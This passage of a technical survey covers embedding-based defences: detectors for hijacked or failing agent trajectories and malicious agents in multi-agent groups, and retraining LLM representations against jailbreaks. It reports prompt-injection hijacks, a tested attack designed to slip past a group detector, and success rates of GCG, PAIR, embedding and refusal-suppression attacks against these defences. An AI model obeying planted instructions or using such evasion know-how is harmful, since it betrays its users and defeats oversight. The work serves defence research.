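Gill and colleagues ran three language models 50 times on each of many tasks in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept the tasks with both successes and failures. They embedded every action and observation with a frozen text encoder. Their model, Precog-RM, passes these embeddings through a small transformer, a network in which each step's embedding can depend on all the others, and averages the results. It then measures the distance from this average to two prototypes, the average successful run and the average failed run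 of the same task. On tasks not used in training, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.777 to 0.950 across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, with prototypes computed from about 33 labelled runs per task. Runs on the medical tasks were the hardest to classify, partly because a model can often name the disease from memory, regardless of what it asked the patient.

Only one of the three language models exposes its reasoning, so the test of reasoning text covers only that model, on the customer-service tasks. Simple classifiers fitted to each task reached 0.910 with actions and observations, 0.886 with reasoning alone and 0.906 with all three. The reasoning was informative on its own but did not improve the result when added to actions and observations. It may help more with malicious behaviour, where it could be the only place an agent mentions why it is sending a file.

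Gill and colleagues also varied the encoder, training each version once on customer-service runs:

| Version of the encoder | ROC-AUC on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Full model, no information about order | 0.906 |
| Step positions added | 0.814 |
| Step positions added, steps shuffled at test time | 0.811 |
| No transformer, only a linear layer and an average | 0.803 |
| Learned weights in place of a plain average | 0.901 |

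Letting steps influence one another before averaging raised the score by about 0.10. Adding positions made the model worse, and it barely used them, since shuffling the steps hardly changed its score. Order did help on the function-calling tasks with GPT-5-mini, where a classifier that used pairs of adjacent steps scored 0.948, compared with 0.913 for the same classifier without order and 0.873 for Precog-RM. An attack in which a planted instruction has to come before the harmful action is probably closer to this case.

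### Finding the odd one out in a group of agents

When several agents discuss the same question, a detector can compare them with one another. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, use this to train without any examples of attacks. Their unit is an agent's response in one round of discussion, not its whole history. The procedure is:

1. Turn each agent's response into a vector x with Sentence-BERT, a frozen text encoder.
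2. Join three vectors: the agent's own, the average of the agents that send it messages, and the average of the whole group. A small trained network turns them into the embedding z.
3. During training, pick some agents in a normal conversation at random and corrupt their vectors with noise.
4. Train with a supervised contrastive loss, using "normal" and "corrupted" as the two labels.
5. In use, score each agent by its average cosine similarity to all agents in the group, with the sign reversed.
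6. Flag the agents with the highest scores and cut their links to the others.

The corruption in the third step is

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

where ε is random noise drawn from a normal distribution and α is 0.8. Miao and colleagues call the noise directional, and an appendix describes it as "semantics-aware". The formula does not support that description. It fixes the length of the shift relative to x but draws its direction uniformly at random, without regard to meaning.

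In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to x, so the cosine similarity between x and its corrupted copy is close to 1/√(1 + α²). At α = 0.8, the similarity is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. An intermediate α worked best. On one set of prompt attacks, ROC-AUC was 0.751 at α = 0.8, compared with 0.524 at α = 0.03, where the copy is almost identical to the original, and 0.627 at α = 10, where almost nothing of the original remains.

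Miao and colleagues tested groups in which an attacker controlled three agents through their prompts, tools or memory. They arranged the communication links as a chain, a tree, a star or at random. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, BlindGuard's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, while G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled attackers, never scored below 0.93. But when G-Safeguard was trained on prompt attacks and tested on memory attacks, its average fell to 0.61, below BlindGuard's 0.76. That test covers only one pair of attack types, both on the same set of commonsense questions.

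Detection also reduced the success rate of prompt attacks on those questions in the chain, from 42.3 to 23.7 percent after three rounds. However, the system relied on inside information, because it always flagged three agents, which was the true number. When it used a fixed score threshold instead, the success rate of memory attacks in the star rose from 9.3 to 15.7 percent, compared with 27 percent with no defence.

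The contribution of the contrastive training is less clear, because much of the signal was already in the frozen text encoder. Miao and colleagues applied the same score directly to the Sentence-BERT vectors, with no training. Averaged over the four layouts, this gave 0.70 on prompt attacks and 0.73 on memory attacks, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for BlindGuard. In the randomly linked groups, the untrained version was slightly better on prompt attacks.

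Random noise can represent a response that departs from the discussion in any direction, such as a request for personal data in the middle of a quiz. It represents on-topic lies poorly, because an agent that defends a wrong answer in the group's usual style may move the embedding far less than 39 degrees. Miao and colleagues found that the detector missed such lies on a question about the chance that a pupil will have to hand in homework. The malicious agents added plausible caveats, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway. The detector also flagged honest agents that reasoned in an unusual format. Training on normal responses with added noise does not show the encoder how much honest agents can differ.

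However, when Miao and colleagues tested an attack designed to exploit this weakness, it had little effect. They gave the attackers the correct answer and told them to imitate its reasoning while defending the wrong one. Average ROC-AUC stayed at 0.79. The imitation may have been crude, since they used one fixed prompt and did not optimise the responses against the detector.

### Comparing each agent with the conversation's theme

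*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which also trains only on normal conversations. XG-Guard averages the embeddings of all agents in a conversation to form a prototype of its theme, then scores each agent by its distance from that prototype. BlindGuard also compares agents with a group centre, because an agent's average cosine similarity to everyone in the group equals the dot product of its embedding, scaled to unit length, with the mean of all the embeddings scaled the same way. Both rules need most agents to be honest, since otherwise the attackers determine the centre.

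XG-Guard differs more in its training, which pairs each agent with the theme of its own conversation as a positive and with the theme of a randomly chosen other conversation as a negative. The negatives are therefore embeddings of real discussions, whereas BlindGuard's corrupted vectors may not correspond to any possible text. XG-Guard's negatives still represent only one kind of deviation, an agent that belongs in a different conversation.

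XG-Guard also embeds the individual tokens (words and word fragments) in a response, because an attack may occupy only a few of them. It computes one anomaly score from the whole response and another from the tokens, multiplies the token score by the covariance of the two scores, and adds the result to the whole-response score. If the two scores tend to disagree, the covariance is negative and flips the sign of the token score, so the method favors the whole-response score.

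Pan and colleagues tested both systems under the same conditions. The table gives ROC-AUC averaged over the four layouts:

| Attack | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, commonsense questions | 0.779 | 0.897 | 0.996 |
| Prompts, exam questions | 0.832 | 0.932 | 0.990 |
| Prompts, arithmetic problems | 0.666 | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Tools | 0.858 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
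| Memory, PoisonRAG | 0.813 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Memory, commonsense questions | 0.743 | 0.938 | 0.958 |

The tokens seem to account for more of the improvement than the theme does. Pan and colleagues removed the token score and tested three of these attacks in trees and stars. Comparing only whole responses with the theme, the system averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.886 across the six tests, against 0.832 for BlindGuard and 0.962 for the complete XG-Guard. It scored below BlindGuard in two of them. Taking a plain average of the two scores was worse than leaving the token score out, and ROC-AUC on tool attacks fell to about 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

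An analyst can also use the token scores to decide what to check. The scores were high for phrases such as "find the personal details", but sometimes also for punctuation marks, because the text encoder mixes information from neighbouring words into each token's embedding.

### A label for every step

Neither system locates the moment an agent goes wrong. For that, Pinjari and Saint-Germain built AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic trajectories from email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. Each of its 71,024 steps has one of four labels: benign, injection point (the agent reads a planted instruction and later follows it), hijacked, or failed injection (the agent reads the instruction and refuses).

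The 5,536 attacked trajectories follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps and then recovers. In a delayed execution, the agent continues the user's task, takes one hijacked step and then resumes the task. Another 4,000 trajectories are ordinary and benign, and 1,500 contain an attack that the agent resists. The last 1,500 are benign but built to look suspicious, like the email thread about the audit. Words from a list of 26 suspicious terms appear in 97 percent of these but only 71 percent of the attacked trajectories, so a detector could not rely on counting such words.

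A language model also misjudged the suspicious-looking benign trajectories. Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated the whole collection with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used the same model to review it. The model rejected 1,494 of these 1,500 trajectories, typically because they contained suspicious content. A manual audit of 1,200 trajectories from all categories found 99.6 percent of the labels correct, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain attributed the disagreement to the model's errors. Using the model's verdicts to choose training pairs would therefore have turned almost all of these hard negatives into positives.

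The collection has shortcuts of its own. Among the observations with planted instructions, 29 percent include an address at the invented internet domain ext-audit.com, and three quarters of the suspicious-looking benign trajectories mention $5,000. A larger problem is that, because the generation jobs ran in parallel, most jobs in every domain except email created their own invented users, so a user often appears in only one category of trajectory. A lookup table that finds the same user and contacts in the training data and predicts their most common category separated attacked from other trajectories with 86.1 percent accuracy, compared with 55.8 percent for always giving the more common answer.

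### Adding the missing context

DriftNet applies the argument about context directly. A frozen sentence encoder embeds the text of each step, including the tool, the agent's stated thought, the arguments and the observation. Four additional numbers describe the email addresses and web links in the arguments, mainly whether they lie outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A small transformer with position information processes the sequence, classifying the whole trajectory and labelling each step. DriftNet trains with cross-entropy, so it is a classifier on top of embeddings and does not learn a distance.

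Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained it on some tasks and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on six simple features, including external recipients and suspicious words. The table shows the percentage of test trajectories that each model flagged:

| Trajectories | Logistic regression | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2 | 99.8 |
| Partial hijack | 11.1 | 98.6 |
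| Delayed execution | 17.1 | 93.2 |
| Ordinary benign | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Resisted attack | 17.0 | 0 |
| Benign but suspicious-looking | 8.3 | 2.9 |

DriftNet also found the exact injection point in 98.7 percent of the attacked trajectories. The simple model had information about external recipients too, but it missed most attacks in which only one or two steps served the attacker. Using the text and the sequence together therefore improves detection a great deal.

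Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not train a version without the four context numbers, so it is unknown how much those numbers add. The errors are at least consistent with the argument. In 11 of the 12 missed attacks, the hijacked actions were internal ones, such as freezing a card, which the four numbers do not cover. In 9 of the 12, the supposed injection contained no recognisable instruction, so those misses may be due to flawed data. Several false alarms came from web tasks, where honest agents also visit outside sites.

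Whether a recipient is outside the user's organisation is only a rough proxy for whether the user gave permission. For the benign trajectories that look suspicious, the generator was instructed to keep recipients inside the organisation, but real users do ask agents to send documents to an outside accountant. Pinjari and Saint-Germain list such cases as an addition for a later version.

The stated thoughts may make the task easier than it would be with real agents. The generation instructions required a resisting agent to explain its refusal and a recovering agent to name what had gone wrong. The refusal explanations average 54 words, while the average thought in the collection is 79 characters long. DriftNet receives this text, so its perfect score on resisted attacks may partly reflect the explanations. Retraining it on actions and observations alone would show how much it depends on the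 stated thoughts.

Another possible explanation is that the model recognises the invented users. A lookup by user reaches 86.9 percent accuracy even when the test tasks are new. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that a user's identity can't explain the correct labels for individual steps, but a model that recognised the user could often guess where the injection was. In most domains an invented user often belongs to a single attack pattern, and each pattern usually has the planted instruction at the same step. The instruction is at step 2 in almost all partial hijacks, delayed executions and resisted attacks, and at step 3 in 91 percent of full hijacks.

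The email trajectories are a better check because the same users appear in every category, and the lookup does worse on them than always giving the more common answer. DriftNet still caught 98.7 percent of the email attacks and flagged 0.5 percent of the other email trajectories, so it must have learned something besides who the user was. That could include the invented domain or the style of the generated thoughts.

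A detector that does well on new tasks could still have learned traces of the instructions used to generate the trajectories. One model wrote every trajectory, and each category had its own instructions with a single worked example, which the model tended to copy. Those traces would be absent from another generator's output and from the logs of real agents, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain do not claim that DriftNet works on either.

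Gill and colleagues measured transfer using trajectories of agents working through benchmark tasks. Precog-RM averaged 0.795 when trained on one language model's runs and tested on another's. When trained on two models' runs, it reached 0.835 on the third, not far below the roughly 0.86 it scored on models seen in training. On a benchmark not used in training, it did no better than an encoder with random weights, and sometimes worse.

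## Retraining a language model's own representations

The detectors described so far leave the program, network or agent they observe unchanged. When the behaviour comes from a language model, a metric loss can change the model itself. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called an internal state, which later layers use to predict the next token. These states are embeddings, and fine-tuning can move the states for harmful exchanges away from their old positions and from the benign states. No detector measures the distances afterwards. If the training works, the model refuses a harmful request or its answer breaks down into gibberish.

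*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the internal states behind a harmful answer don't depend on how an attacker disguises the request, so a model that can no longer use those states should also resist unfamiliar attacks. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, an openly available chat model, retraining reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, averaged over ten test settings. Protection carried over less well to unfamiliar kinds of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained on one of six categories of harm at a time, protection in the others depended largely on how close they were to the training category.

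A separate classifier that reads the unmodified model's states can prevent most of the harmful answers that retraining prevents. The best such classifier reduced harmful answers from 32.6 to 6.8 percent over five settings, while circuit breakers reduced them to 3.1 percent with a similar rate of refusals on harmless requests. The attackers in this test did not try to evade the classifier.

### Four properties and two triplets

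Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, start from four properties that the fine-tuned model should have:

1. The states for benign exchanges stay close to their old positions, so ordinary answers hardly change.
2. The states for harmful exchanges leave their old positions, because the rest of the model could still turn the old states into harmful answers.
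3. Benign and harmful states lie far apart.
4. Harmful states lie close together, which favours a uniform response, such as a refusal, over a detailed answer to each request.

Let b and h be the states of a benign and a harmful exchange in the original model, b′ and h′ the states of the same exchanges in the fine-tuned model, and c the average of all the new harmful states in the batch. Two triplet losses, which penalise an anchor unless its negative is farther away than its positive by a margin, cover all four properties:

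benign term = max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, c) + 500)

harmful term = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + 1500)

The benign term pulls each benign state towards its old position and pushes it away from the harmful centre. The harmful term pulls each harmful state towards that centre and pushes it away from its old position. Suppose a harmful state is 300 from the centre and 1,000 from its old position. With a margin of 1,500, its loss is 300 − 1,000 + 1,500 = 800. The loss reaches zero when the state is 1,800 from its old position, if it stays 300 from the centre.

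The distance d is an equally weighted mix of Euclidean and cosine distance. Since a cosine distance can't exceed 2, gaps of 500 or 1,500 must come mainly from the Euclidean part.

The benign term can also leave drift in a benign state unpenalised. If the state has moved 300 from its old position and the harmful centre is 800 away, the term is zero, though a shift that large might spoil ordinary answers. To limit the damage, a third term measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on benign text, which is zero when their next-token probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The full loss adds the benign, harmful and divergence terms with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9.

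Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples. Most chat models already refuse plain harmful requests, so their internal states on these requests may differ from their states during a successful attack. A second version, "Triplet + Adv", therefore takes 30 percent of its harmful states from attacks simulated inside the model during training. These are hard negatives, meaning harmful states that resemble benign ones.

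### Circuit breakers and RepBend as special cases

The circuit-breaker loss is

L = α‖b′ − b‖² + β·max(0, cos(h′, h))

If d is the cosine distance, the second part equals max(0, 1 − d(h′, h)). This is the harmful triplet term with a margin of 1 and no pull towards a centre. It reaches zero once the new state h′ is at right angles to the old state h. If the old state is (1, 0), both (0, 1) and (0, −1) satisfy it, and a space with many dimensions has far more such directions. Some may lie close to benign states, and the loss does not prevent this.

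The loss also closely resembles the pairwise contrastive loss of Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun. Each pair consists of the old and new states of the same text, and counts as positive if the text is benign and negative if it is harmful.

RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, uses

L = ½‖b′ − b‖ − α‖h′ − h‖ − β·S + γ·KL

where S is the average cosine similarity between the new states for harmful requests and KL is the divergence on benign text. Raising S makes the harmful states point in a common direction. But the second part has no margin, so moving a harmful state farther always lowers the loss, and developers have to decide when to stop training. Simko and colleagues prove that RepBend without its KL term is a triplet loss with an arbitrarily large margin. Such a margin never switches the loss off, which removes a main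 practical advantage of a triplet loss.

| Property that the loss enforces | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign states stay in place | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful states leave their old positions | yes | yes | yes |
| Benign and harmful states separate | no | no | yes |
| Harmful states cluster | no | yes | yes |

Yousefpour and colleagues found that RepBend increased the distance between the states for harmful and harmless prompts, especially in the later layers, even though no term in its loss enforces this separation.

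### Two judges, two verdicts

Simko and colleagues compared their models with the released circuit-breaker and RepBend versions of Llama 3 8B. They used two automated text attacks, GCG and the stronger REINFORCE-GCG, on 80 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They also used an embedding attack on 41 requests. This attack needs access to the model's internals and is more powerful than a text attack. They ran it in six configurations and kept the most harmful answer to each request.

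Two classifiers judged the answers. HarmBench's classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict, while StrongREJECT gives a score from 0 to 1, with scores above 0.5 counting as successful attacks. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks:

| Model | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.50 | 40.00 | 100.00 | 90.24 |
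| Circuit breakers | 13.75 | 3.75 | 90.24 | 29.27 |
| RepBend | 11.25 | 6.25 | 73.17 | 39.02 |
| Triplet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 65.85 | 12.20 |
| Triplet + Adv | 3.75 | 2.50 | 75.61 | 4.88 |

Ordinary GCG never succeeded against either triplet model and succeeded less than 3 percent of the time against the other two defences.

HarmBench counted 27 of 41 embedding attacks on the triplet model as successful, while StrongREJECT counted 5. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench often judges an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. These defences are designed to make harmful answers break down, so they are especially likely to produce answers that begin by agreeing and then turn into gibberish. StrongREJECT is probably a better measure of what an attacker gains. The choice of judge also changes which triplet model looks better against the embedding attack.

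The paper's introduction reports that the attack success rate fell from 29 to 5 percent for embedding attacks and from 14 to 0 percent for REINFORCE-GCG, relative to circuit breakers rather than the original model. The embedding attack comparison uses StrongREJECT and Triplet + Adv, and the REINFORCE-GCG comparison uses HarmBench and the plain triplet model.

The attack's configuration matters as much as the judge, and testing only one configuration can make a weak defence look strong. Scored with StrongREJECT, one configuration succeeded on 12 percent of requests against circuit breakers and 2 percent against RepBend, while another succeeded on 2 percent and 20 percent respectively. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported a success rate of 3.33 percent for an embedding attack on RepBend. With the same classifier, the six configurations ranged from 2 to 37 percent individually and reached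 73 percent when combined.

The triplet model kept its general abilities. It scored 63.9 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge, compared with 63.7 for the original model. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 74.3 percent, compared with 75.4 for the original. RepBend fell to 49.1 percent on GSM8K in the same tests, although Yousefpour and colleagues had measured 73.0. Neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested 250 such questions, and the triplet model answered 98.0 percent of them, compared with 94.8 percent for the original.

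### Which part of the loss helps?

Simko and colleagues also trained models with parts of the triplet loss removed. The table gives the number of requests, out of 41, on which the embedding attack succeeded:

| What the loss enforces | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Benign states stay, harmful states leave | 38 | 9 |
| The same, with clustering of harmful states | 32 | 3 |
| All four properties | 27 | 5 |
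| All four properties, with simulated attacks in training | 31 | 2 |

Clustering the harmful states reduced successful attacks by both HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's counts. Separating harmful states from benign ones, which neither older loss enforces, reduced them by HarmBench's count but not by StrongREJECT's. Against GCG, adding separation prevented the one remaining successful attack. Simko and colleagues conclude that the separation term is important, but differences of a few requests are weak evidence.

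Training details seem to matter at least as much. The version with clustering but no separation term enforces the same properties as RepBend, yet by StrongREJECT's count the attack succeeded on 3 requests against it and 16 against the released RepBend model. The two models differ in their margins, distances and other settings, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

### Translations and capital letters

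A defence that works only on English text in ordinary spelling would be easy to avoid. To test for this, Simko and colleagues took 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and made ten altered versions of each prompt and response. Five had random capital letters, and five were translations into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian. Their measure, the mean minimum distance ratio, works as follows:

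1. Measure how far fine-tuning moved the state of the unaltered text.
2. Measure how far it moved the state of each altered version.
3. Divide each distance for an altered version by the distance for the unaltered text.
4. Keep the smallest of the ten ratios, then average over all behaviours and layers.

If fine-tuning moved the original by 10, the Chinese version by 9 and the least affected version, a capitalised one, by 6, the behaviour's ratio is 6/10, or 0.6. A ratio near 1 means the defence affects even the least affected version about as much as the original.

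With Euclidean distance, the ratio was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the full triplet loss, with or without simulated attacks. With cosine distance, the ratios were 0.49, 0.64 and 0.66, and adding simulated attacks raised the triplet loss's ratio to 0.70. The triplet loss transfers better by this measure, though its lead over RepBend is small with cosine distance.

The ratio doesn't show whether the model refuses a translated request, because it is calculated without judging the model's answers. It also excludes benign text, so a model whose states all moved by the same amount would score a perfect 1 even if it had become useless. The ratio compares a model's state movements only with one another, so a defence that barely moves any state can score as well as one that moves them all a long way. RepBend and the triplet version without clustering or separation both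 scored 0.70 with Euclidean distance, but the embedding attack succeeded on 16 requests against RepBend and 9 against the triplet version, according to StrongREJECT.

### Other models and other testers

The results were weaker on Mistral 7B, another open chat model, which Simko and colleagues trained with the settings from Llama. The embedding attack succeeded on 34.2 percent of requests against the triplet model and 41.5 percent against circuit breakers when scored with StrongREJECT. The triplet model did worse when scored with HarmBench, at 97.6 percent against 85.4. Better settings might help, since *HARC* (2026) reports that the Llama settings for circuit breakers undertrained Qwen 2.5 7B, which needed stronger and longer training.

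If a model treats a benign request as harmful, its answer can become incoherent. This happened to a model trained with RepBend on a GSM8K problem about counting bugs in a garden. It began the calculation correctly, then repeated meaningless word fragments. Simko and colleagues warn that their own models could also fail this way, which could be dangerous where people depend on the answer.

Muhamed and colleagues, who propose a competing defence, independently tested the released Llama models. They averaged the verdicts of three judges, including the two that Simko's team used. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. PAIR is an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language. The last column covers attacks that suppress refusal inside the model.

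| Model | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR | Refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 27.7 | 55.1 | 85.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.3 | 3.8 | 32.1 | 1.1 |
| RepBend | 0.0 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 4.8 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 0.4 | 39.8 | 18.1 |
| Triplet + Adv | 25.6 | 22.2 | 43.6 | 7.7 |

The plain triplet model again resists GCG almost completely, but it answers two in five requests rewritten by PAIR. These rewritten requests may produce states close to the benign ones, which the training keeps in place. Triplet + Adv answers a quarter of plain harmful requests, far more than the undefended model. It also answers 22.2 percent of requests under GCG, although Simko and colleagues measured zero. Different judges may explain part of this gap, but the original experiments did not report results for plain requests.

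The circuit-breaker model is an unreliable basis for comparison too. Yousefpour and colleagues found that the released version answered 52.4 percent of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, while a version they trained themselves answered 89.2 percent. In *AnchorRep* (2026), the released version scored 0.76 points above the original Llama on a ten-point conversation test, and a retrained one scored 0.18 below it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) even reports that circuit breakers lowered the share of safe answers on 100 GCG prompts from 84 percent to 65 percent. A new method's lead over the released model may therefore be partly due to the particular copy used.

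There is also an argument against clustering harmful states. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that if a model responds to every harmful request with the same kind of refusal, an attacker has a single direction to remove. They instead train the model to move towards a safe answer on a related topic, which varies with the request. They also found that harmful and benign states become harder to tell apart as a harmful answer gets longer, so they train the model to recover partway through an answer. Circuit breakers, the only one of the four defences without clustering, did best when refusal was suppressed, which fits their argument, but the models differ in too many other ways for this result to be conclusive.

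None of these methods guarantees protection against someone who optimises an attack against the new states. When Muhamed and colleagues let attackers repeatedly adapt to the defended model, the highest success rate was 58 percent against RepBend and 75 percent against circuit breakers. Anyone who has the model's weights can also fine-tune it again. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, including Simko, 2026) measured how harmful a model's answers were after such tampering, using StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the triplet model averaged 0.26 and the undefended model 0.35. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85. *RefusalGuard* (2026) addresses the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning by preserving the existing arrangement of states, but an attacker has no reason to use it.

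## What shape the trained embedding takes, and how to measure it

The triplet defence for language models is designed to gather harmful states into one cluster so that the model responds uniformly to harmful requests. The supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) also pulls each class together, even when an analyst will later need to tell its members apart. At its optimum, SupCon places all malicious training examples at a single point. Several common measurements are poor indicators of how close a real encoder is to this optimum and of whether its embedding is useful.

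### Why each class collapses to a point

Graf, Hofer and colleagues proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) that the SupCon loss reaches its minimum only when all examples of a class share one embedding and the class points form a regular simplex, with all points equally far apart. Two classes lie opposite each other, and three form an equilateral triangle. With K classes, the cosine similarity between any two class points is −1/(K − 1).

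For two classes, we can see why from a single batch. An anchor in the batch has P positives and N negatives, and its average cosine similarity is p to the positives and n to the negatives.

1. The anchor's loss is the logarithm of the total over all other examples, minus p/τ, where τ is the temperature.
2. For a given average similarity, a sum of exponentials is smallest when all its terms are equal. The total is therefore at least P·exp(p/τ) + N·exp(n/τ).
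3. Subtracting p/τ from its logarithm gives L ≥ log(P + N·exp((n − p)/τ)).
4. This bound falls as the gap between p and n widens. The widest possible gap is 2, when every positive points in the anchor's direction and every negative points the opposite way.

Three or more classes can't all be opposite one another. If K vectors of length 1 all have similarity c to each other, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c can't fall below −1/(K − 1).

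Graf and colleagues assume classes of equal size and an encoder that can produce any arrangement of embeddings. The four steps above don't depend on class sizes, so with two classes the opposite points remain optimal even when attacks are rare. Mildenberger and colleagues found that both classes collapsed together on imbalanced images, so training must have failed to reach the optimum.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same collapse for a related supervised loss. In theory, switching to cross-entropy doesn't avoid the collapse either, because Graf and colleagues found that cross-entropy has the same optimal arrangement when the length of the embeddings is capped.

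Real networks come close to the theoretical optimum. Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image network on the ten classes of CIFAR10. Its SupCon loss was 824.731 after 100,000 steps and 824.523 after 500,000, compared with a theoretical minimum of 824.487. SupCon also gathered the training images more tightly around their class averages than cross-entropy did. But this network's final layer never outputs negative numbers, so two embeddings can't be more than 90 degrees apart. That matters little for ten classes, whose ideal angle is 96 degrees, but it would rule out the ideal 180 degrees between malicious and benign examples.

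### What collapse costs, and two remedies

Collapse erases the differences between attack types, as in the earlier example of the two kinds of ransomware. The theorem also applies only to the training data, so a new type of attack could land near the malicious point, near the benign point (as some unseen attacks did in Wilkie and colleagues' work) or anywhere else.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, measured this loss of detail in image datasets. They trained encoders on broad labels, then froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier to recognise the narrower classes within each broad one. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. The broad classes are animals and vehicles for CIFAR10, and low and high handwritten digits for MNIST.

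| Training | CIFAR10 (2 broad classes) | MNIST (2) | CIFAR100 (20) | TinyImageNet (67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 51.8 | 95.4 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| InfoNCE, no labels | 77.6 | 98.4 | 60.5 | 44.9 |
| SupCon and class-conditional InfoNCE | 77.1 | 98.5 | 58.7 | 45.8 |
| The same with an autoencoder | 79.1 | 99.0 | 65.0 | 49.6 |

Under complete collapse, the classifier could reach only 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR10, because it could get just one kind of animal and one kind of vehicle right. SupCon reached 51.8 percent, so its encoder kept some detail, but much less than an encoder trained without labels.

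The class-conditional loss in the third row takes an example's altered copy as the positive and other members of its class as the negatives, so it pushes the members of a class apart. Chen and colleagues point out that if the encoder is flexible enough, two examples of the same class can swap places without changing the loss. The loss could therefore spread malware out while scattering every family at random, so something else has to keep similar inputs together. Altered copies partly do this, and leaving them out lowered performance by 35.4 percentage points. The autoencoder also helps because its embedding has to contain enough detail to reconstruct the input.

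Chen and colleagues argue that collapse is easier with fewer broad classes, which would make the malicious-or-benign split prone to it. The class-conditional loss added 25.3 points on CIFAR10 but only 2.6 on CIFAR100. Yet MNIST also has two broad classes and lost little, so the data matter too. The remedy may also work less well on network traffic, which is hard to alter safely.

A simpler remedy mixes SupCon with ordinary InfoNCE, giving InfoNCE a weight of α and SupCon a weight of 1 − α. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, derived the exact condition for avoiding collapse at the optimum. With m classes of n examples each, it is

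α > (mn − 1 + E) / (mn − n + nE), where E = exp(m / ((m − 1)τ))

For two large classes, InfoNCE prevents complete collapse when its weight exceeds a threshold of about 0.24 at τ = 1 and 0.04 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 the threshold is close to 1/n, so even a small weight is enough.

Keeping more detail within classes leaves less room to separate them. Lee and colleagues measure within-class variance, the average squared distance of a class's embeddings from their mean, and between-class variance, the same quantity for the class means. For embeddings of length 1, the two add up to at most 1. An encoder trained on 100 classes of images did best on eleven other image tasks with a moderate within-class variance of 0.13. Its average accuracy was 69.1 percent at α = 0.5, compared with 68.0 percent for the supervised loss alone and 63.1 percent for InfoNCE alone. The gain over the supervised loss alone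 is small, though a model trained on only two classes might have more lost detail to recover.

Lee and colleagues also warn against Chen's class-conditional loss, because one arrangement that minimises it puts members of the same class farther apart than members of different classes. In Chen's experiments, however, combining SupCon with this loss was at most half a point worse than combining it with ordinary InfoNCE, and was 5.5 points better on a version of CIFAR100 with uneven classes.

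Both remedies preserve differences between known examples, which may help to distinguish a new attack type if it differs in the same ways, but they don't determine where the new type will be placed in the embedding.

### Five measurements on four flows

Wang and Isola proposed two measurements, alignment and uniformity, in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020). Researchers also use the silhouette score, nearest-neighbour purity and anisotropy. For embeddings z of length 1, the definitions are:

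- **Alignment** is the mean of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over positive pairs. A low value means that the pairs lie close together.
- **Uniformity** is the logarithm of the mean of exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) over all pairs. A low value means that the embeddings are spread out.
- **The silhouette score** is the mean of (b − a)/max(a, b). For each example, a is the average distance to the rest of its class and b the average distance to the nearest other class. The score runs from −1 to 1.
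- **Nearest-neighbour purity** is the average share of an example's k nearest neighbours that have its label.
- **Anisotropy** is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs.

The formulas for alignment and uniformity follow Mildenberger and colleagues, with members of the same class as the positive pairs.

Suppose an encoder places two benign and two malicious flows on a circle. The table compares five arrangements, using one nearest neighbour for purity.

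| Arrangement | Benign | Malicious | Alignment | Uniformity | Silhouette | Purity | Anisotropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
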